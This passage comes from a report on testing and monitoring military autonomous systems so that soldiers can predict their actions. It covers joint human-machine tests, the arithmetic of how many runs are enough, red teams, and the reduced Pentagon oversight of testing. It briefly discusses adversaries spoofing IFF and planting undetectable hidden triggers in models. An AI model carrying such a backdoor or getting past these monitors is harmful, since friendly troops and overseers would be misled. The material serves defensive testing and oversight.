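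An enemy may also learn to predict the behaviour that friendly troops can predict. But an enemy who learns what a vehicle is forbidden to do learns less than one who discovers its plan. Suppose a vehicle chooses at random among 16 routes. An enemy who knows this faces 4 bits of uncertainty. If commanders forbid four of the routes to protect troops there, and the enemy finds out, 12 routes remain and the uncertainty falls only to 3.6 bits. The troops on the forbidden routes know for certain that the vehicle won't come their way.

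The boundaries of a box are more useful to an enemy who can shelter just outside them, so commanders need to move the boundaries. Firing thresholds may need even more protection. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire. An enemy who knows that a machine treats a missing IFF reply as hostile could try to jam the replies of friendly aircraft. Keeping the rule secret helps, but it is better to change it so that a missing reply alone never justifies firing.

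Allies won't share everything, because sensor data can reveal how well a radar works and target files can expose intelligence sources. But they don't need a full shared picture to avoid interfering with each other. They can exchange the zones and times in which their weapons may fire, the weapons control status and what it means in practice, the return routes of drones that lose their links, and warnings about faulty identification. This is a small amount of information, and much of it expires within hours.

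It still requires trust, because a country may not want to admit that its IFF is failing, and its partners can't easily check that its machines obey the limits it has announced. Joint rehearsals offer a partial check, because partners can watch whether a drone stops at the edge of its box. Gallego also asked whether allies had received briefings on American autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often. Regular briefings would be an easy first step. No cause has been published for the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026, however, so nobody can say whether briefings would have prevented it.

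## Testing people and machines as one team

A supply vehicle that halts for every warm body within fifty metres could pass a thousand trials on a test range, with its camera, brakes and software all meeting their specifications. But those trials wouldn't show whether the driver behind it expects a halt in the dark, on a path that looks empty. A better camera that found twice as many people would raise the vehicle's score on the range, but the driver would also face twice as many halts with no visible cause.

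Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) observe in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that military testers have concentrated on how well and how reliably a device works, and not on how it fits in with its operators. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. To find out whether people can predict a machine, testers have to put both in the same exercise and ask the people.

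### A joint prediction test

Suppose four soldiers and an armed autonomous vehicle are guarding a road, as in the truck example, but the vehicle's gun is a harmless laser. A joint test could have five steps:

1. Testers record what each side perceives. They log the vehicle's sensor readings, stored data and estimates, and they film the soldiers' view of the road and their screens. Satellite receivers on every truck supply the true positions.
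2. They inject one difference. For example, they tell the soldiers about a friendly convoy but leave it off the schedule they load into the vehicle.
3. They stop the exercise when the first truck is 300 metres away. Each soldier separately writes down how likely the vehicle is to hold fire, give a warning, move or shoot in the next ten seconds.
4. They restart the exercise and score the predictions against what the vehicle does.
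5. They repeat the run after disclosing the difference, in this case by telling the soldiers that the vehicle has no record of the convoy.

Testers could inject many other differences in the same way:

| Injected difference | What the machine has | What its teammates have | What they predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead IFF set on a friendly jet | No reply to its queries | The jet's flight plan | Whether the machine will treat the jet as hostile |
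| Old map | A bridge that still stands | A report that shelling destroyed it | Which road the machine will take |
| Spoofed position | Coordinates 600 metres off | A landmark they recognise | Where the machine will turn |
| Unbriefed convoy | An empty traffic schedule | This morning's briefing | Whether the machine will fire |

Asking soldiers for the probability of each action the vehicle might take gives testers more information than asking for a single guess. A soldier who gave "shoot" a 5% chance scores 4.3 bits of surprise if the vehicle shoots, while one who gave it 70% scores 0.5. This score doesn't measure consequences, so testers should separately count dangerous errors, such as a shot or sudden movement that a soldier thought very unlikely.

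Comparing the two conditions helps show why soldiers mispredict the vehicle. Suppose they make 26 correct predictions out of 40 (65%) before the disclosure and 36 out of 40 (90%) after it. Much of the trouble then came from missing information, which a message or a better display might fix. If accuracy had stayed at 65%, the soldiers probably didn't understand how the vehicle uses its information and would need training. With so few predictions, though, the true improvement could be anything from about 8 to 42 percentage points.

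Several details could spoil the comparison. People predicted the robot Pepper's behaviour much better after a single demonstration, so soldiers who always did the run with the disclosure second would probably improve from practice alone. Half the teams should therefore start with the disclosure, or fresh teams should do each run. Some stops should come when there is no difference, or the soldiers will learn to expect one at every stop. Testers should also send the disclosure over the radio or tablet that soldiers would use in battle, because a tester's explanation in a quiet tent shows only what perfect communication would achieve.

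Stopping the exercise to ask soldiers to predict the vehicle's next move makes them start paying attention to it. Testers should therefore include runs without stops and watch what people do, for example whether anyone walks in front of a vehicle that is about to move.

Most of the methods needed to test people and machines as one team are old. In the 1980s the engineer Mica Endsley developed a way to measure pilots' situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. Experimenters freeze a flight simulator at random moments, blank the displays, ask the pilot questions and compare the answers with the simulator's records. This suits a test of what soldiers already had in mind, though critics object that the freezes interrupt the task and test memory. One alternative leaves the displays on and times the answers, which suits a test of what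 soldiers could have found out.

Weather forecasters have long scored their probability forecasts against outcomes, and engineers routinely inject faults into software and hardware. The new proposal combines these methods. Testers give the machine and its human teammates different information, score the teammates' predictions of what the machine will do, and then repeat the run after telling the teammates about the difference. The combined method has no track record, so testers should first try it on a team whose problems they already know, to see whether it finds them.

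### How many runs are enough

Wrong predictions can still happen even if a test finds none. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no wrong predictions in 300 independent runs is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So after 300 clean runs, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

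If one of the 300 predictions is wrong, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. Testers would then need about 474 runs in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%.

Even a 1% limit on wrong predictions may not be strict enough. At that rate, a soldier who has to predict an armed vehicle's behaviour 20 times a day would be wrong about once every five days. Most of those mistakes would be harmless, but the soldier wouldn't know beforehand which ones.

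The rule also assumes independent runs. If ten soldiers each make 30 predictions, each soldier's answers will tend to be similar, because a soldier who misunderstands the vehicle once will probably misunderstand it again. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one soldier's answers, the 300 predictions give only as much information as about 77 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 4%. Recruiting more soldiers therefore helps more than testing the same ones for longer.

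Different conditions multiply the work. Suppose a team's machine can meet the following:

- 4 sensor states, such as working, dirty, misaligned and dead
- 4 link states, such as working, slow, one-way and jammed
- 5 environments, such as desert, forest, town, snow and coast
- 3 ages of data, such as an hour, a day and a month

That makes 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 240 combinations. Testing each one 30 times takes 7,200 runs. If each run takes 20 minutes, including the reset, one range operating eight hours a day would need 300 working days, or 60 weeks.

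Even then, the tests would give less assurance about any one combination than about the average. If all 7,200 runs were free of errors, the average error rate across the combinations would be below about one in 2,400. But 30 error-free runs in a single combination are consistent with an error rate of up to about 10% there. If soldiers are wrong 5% of the time in a combination, there is a 21% chance that its 30 runs will show no errors.

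Testers need far fewer runs if they cover pairs of conditions instead of every full combination. In this example, 20 well-chosen combinations pair every sensor state with every link state, environment and age of data, and cover all the other pairs too. At 30 runs each, that takes 600 runs, or five working weeks. These runs would catch a problem that requires only a jammed link and an old map, but could miss one that also requires snow. Covering every set of three conditions takes 80 combinations and 2,400 runs.

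### Simulation, targeted search and red teams

A simulator can run a machine's software through more scenarios in a night than a test range could stage in a decade. People are the most expensive part of a joint test, so testers should use simulation to choose which scenarios to run with them.

Testers could run the software twice in each simulated scene, once with the machine's information and once with its teammates', and flag scenes where it acts differently. They would flag the truck example, because the vehicle fires when given its own information but would hold its fire if given the soldier's. If they flagged 2% of 100,000 scenes, they could choose 100 varied examples from the 2,000 and stage those with soldiers. The method would miss cases in which a person and the software have the same information but interpret it differently.

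Testers can also have a program change a scene little by little until the machine does something dangerous. Such searches are good at finding failures, but testers can't learn much from them about how often the failures happen. Suppose soldiers mispredict a machine 20% of the time when its IFF is dead and 1% of the time when it works. If testers give it a dead IFF in half of the runs, they will see errors in 10.5% of them. If IFF is dead on only 2% of real missions, the error rate in service will be about 1.4%. To estimate the risk, testers also need to run a realistic mix of missions.

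A simulator can also contain the same mistakes as the machine it tests. If its designers used the same cool-weather heat measurements as the armed vehicle's designers, the vehicle's software would look well calibrated. If each truck were equally likely to be friendly or enemy, about 11 of every 100 trucks the vehicle shot at in the simulator would be friendly, compared with 33 on the hot evening described earlier. Running the simulation a million times would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

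The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes how developers of self-driving cars simulate unusual cases that they anticipated or that their cars have already encountered. These simulations omit cases nobody has thought of, and the committee considers it certain that AI models in service will encounter some.

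Live trials are the best check on a simulator, even if there are only a few. Testers can measure heat patterns on a hot evening and compare them with the simulator's predictions. They can also vary the simulator's assumptions, for example by trying likelihood ratios from 1 to 10 for the heat pattern, to see which ones affect the result. It helps to have different people build the simulator and the machine, though both groups may still rely on the same old measurements.

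Red teams, groups that play the enemy, are needed because an average over the 240 combinations doesn't account for an enemy who chooses the conditions. Suppose soldiers mispredict the machine 0.5% of the time in 239 combinations and 30% of the time in one. The average is only about 0.6%, but if an enemy can create the bad combination by jamming a link at the right moment, the team may face the 30% rate when mistakes matter most.

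The National Academies recommended that the Air Force set up red teams for AI and then test against the threats they find. The committee had found that researchers mostly measured attacks on standard datasets, which are inadequate for simulating attacks in operations, and that the effect of attacks on people and AI together was not well understood. Testers could therefore have the red team target the people and the machine together. The red team would score points by getting the machine to do something its teammates thought very unlikely, or by leading the machine and its teammates to the same false picture of the situation.

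The committee also found that many of the attacks in the research need free access to the model, which an enemy is unlikely to have. But defences built against known attacks don't work against new ones, and some hidden triggers that an enemy plants in a model may be undetectable until they go off. If a red team finds no weaknesses, it may just not have tried the right attacks.

### Monitoring in use

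Because testing can't cover everything, teams also need warnings while the system is in use. Detectors of unfamiliar conditions can provide some, but most of their alarms may be false when unfamiliar scenes are rare, as the earlier calculation about image detectors showed. A program can also compare the machine's picture of the situation with its teammates' and raise an alert when they disagree.

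Disagreements are so common that alerting people to all of them would be useless. Suppose that in a typical hour an autonomous drone's picture of the sky differs from an air-defence battery's in 30 harmless ways, such as a late position update, and in one way that matters. A crew alerted to every difference would get an alert about every two minutes and would soon ignore them. The program could instead alert the crew only when the drone would act differently if it had the battery's picture. If that removed nine in ten of the harmless alerts and kept the important one, the crew would get four alerts an hour, one of them worth acting on.

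These comparisons need a working link, so they stop when jamming begins, just as the two pictures start to diverge. They also produce no alert when both pictures contain the same error, for example after the drone and the battery receive the same false report. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that both pictures are accurate, and crews should know when the comparison last ran.

The National Academies committee notes that some developers of self-driving cars selectively save data from moments when the AI and the driver disagree. Armed forces could likewise save data whenever a soldier vetoes a machine's action, jumps out of its way or reports being surprised by what it did. These records would include near misses that accident investigators never see.

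One unit's log is often too short to show that a machine has started surprising its teammates more often. Suppose the rate of surprises triples from 1% of missions to 3%. A unit that raises the alarm at four surprises in 100 missions has only a 35% chance of detecting the increase. If ten units pool their logs and raise the alarm at 18 surprises in 1,000 missions, the chance is over 99%. If the rate stays at 1%, the chance of a false alarm is below 2% in both cases.

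Pooling records is harder for a military than for a car company. Commercial monitoring tools are often designed for constant, fast connections, and the National Academies committee warns that most Air Force operations can't count on such connections, especially in a crisis. Machines at the front would have to store their records and upload them later. Warnings to other units would be delayed, but they might still arrive in time to prevent a second accident.

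### Retesting after an update

The results of a joint test may not hold after an update, because even a more accurate model can make its team perform worse, as experiments by Bansal and colleagues showed. Testers could not repeat all 7,200 runs for every update if updates came often. If a new model came out every three months, four more would arrive during the 60 weeks needed to test the first.

Recorded scenes can shorten the work. Testers can feed the sensor readings and data from old runs into the new software and see where it chooses a different action. If it does so in 2% of 7,200 scenes, they have 144 to restage with people, which takes about six days. The soldiers in those runs should have experience with the old version, because the test also has to measure their habits.

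A recording of an earlier test is reliable for testing new software only until the new software acts differently from the old. If the old version stopped and the new one drives on, the recording doesn't show how an oncoming truck would have reacted, so testers need a simulator or a live run from that point. Recordings also can't reveal problems in situations that no earlier test included.

Changes to data should be treated like changes to software, because a new map, target file or traffic schedule can change what a vehicle does without altering its code. Units may load such files every day. They can't run a joint test each time, but a program could replay a few hundred standard scenes with the new files and show soldiers which actions have changed.

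### Official test practice

The US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. It requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, even after the system has left the conditions its designers expected it to work in. Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024, and the Pentagon's official list, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed it without changes in July 2026.

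Much of the manual fits a joint test well. It requires every test plan to include a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must keep a separate set of test data that developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. Plans must also cover monitoring in service and the changes that would require new tests, such as a new sensor or data feed. The manual's safeguards for fielded systems include automatic alerts and the ability to go back to an earlier version.

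But it sets no pass mark for predictability and includes no method for measuring it. It refers to a system's users, so testers could follow it fully without including the infantry beside a vehicle or the pilots above a battery. It also doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because test procedures for them were not mature. That exclusion has grown more important because the Pentagon's plans for 2026 include AI agents that help manage battles, and such agents usually run on generative models.

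The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, also calls testing of human-machine teaming and emergent behaviour critical to avoiding costly rework. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the new problems that arise when machines act with few or no operators. A machine without an operator may still have many human teammates, and would still need to be tested with them.

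It is less clear how closely practice matches this guidance. In 2023 the National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to measure how well people and systems work together. It thought the service's testers assessed pilots and their aircraft especially well but neglected important aspects of how people work with AI. Manual 5000.101 has since filled one gap the committee identified, the lack of formal guidance from the Pentagon's test office. A later GAO review, reported in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), found that Pentagon test policies were still not fully consistent with involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback during development.

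Civil regulators face a similar problem. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes machines that cooperate with a pilot from machines that collaborate with one, and treats shared awareness of the situation as part of collaboration. Airliners are an easier case than battlefields because usually nobody is trying to deceive the crew, but armed forces looking for ways to test shared awareness could still borrow from civil regulators.

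#### Fewer people to check the tests

The US armed services run their own operational tests, and a central Pentagon office oversees them. In May 2025 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to shrink. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justified this by citing a review that had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery.

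GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that cuts reduced the office's authorised civilian posts from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, before the number rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons. There were about 3 programmes per civilian post before the cuts and 3.8 in January 2026. This ratio understates the strain because some staff now oversee types of weapon in which they have no expertise. Staff told GAO that the cuts increased the risk of weapons reaching the troops with undocumented shortcomings.

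Opinions differ on how much harm was done by halving the staff of the Pentagon's testing-oversight office. Former officials told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025) that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. Others, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*), thought weapons could reach the troops sooner, at the risk of losing independent oversight. Senator Warren's office called the decision "costly and reckless" in a 2026 letter.

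The loss could seriously affect joint tests even if each service tests its own weapons well. The Patriot accidents involved an Army battery and aircraft from other services or countries. An Army tester has little reason to use a Navy pilot's time to find out whether the pilot can predict what an Army battery will do. A central office is well placed to insist on such a test, but it needs people who understand both systems.

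### Fielding first and learning in use

Senior Pentagon officials see slow testing as a danger. The 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War, the Pentagon's newer name, says that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". It requires officials to remove blockers in several areas, including testing and certification, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It also sets a goal of giving soldiers the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and calls for continuous field experiments with feedback in days instead of long trials.

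There is a good argument for fielding autonomous systems before they are fully tested. If 500 autonomous vehicles each go on one mission a day, they complete 15,000 missions in a month, more than twice the 7,200 runs that would keep a test range busy for over a year. Those missions take place in real weather, against a real enemy and beside soldiers who are tired and afraid, which no range can fully reproduce. Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose an autonomous supply vehicle would save the lives of two drivers a month, and a full test takes six months. Waiting for the test would mean 12 more deaths. If fielding the vehicle at once carries a 20% chance of a hidden flaw that would kill ten people before anyone found it, the expected number of deaths from the flaw is only two.

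Waiting can be the better choice for an armed vehicle working close to troops. If it would also save two lives a month, but has a 50% chance of a hidden flaw that would kill 30 people before anyone found it, the expected loss from fielding it at once is 15 lives, against 12 from waiting. These figures are invented to illustrate that the decision depends on how likely a flaw is, how much harm it does before someone notices, and what the machine achieves in the meantime.

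Learning in use also depends on monitoring, and an organisation that fields a system without it takes the risks but learns little. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once in service. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

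The strategy orders officials to track results, measured by speed of deployment, amount of use and effect on the mission. A machine could do well on all three and still regularly surprise the soldiers around it. Counting those surprises would take little extra work, since soldiers could report them in the same feedback.

Commanders can field a machine in stages instead of completing a 60-week test first or not testing at all. They could begin with the 600 runs that cover every pair of conditions, which take five weeks, while the machine does unarmed work well away from troops. As runs without failures and pooled logs accumulate, the machine could move closer to people and later carry weapons. A force already under attack might reasonably skip some of these stages for a machine that defends it against missiles, provided the force tells friendly pilots which tests the machine has not yet passed.
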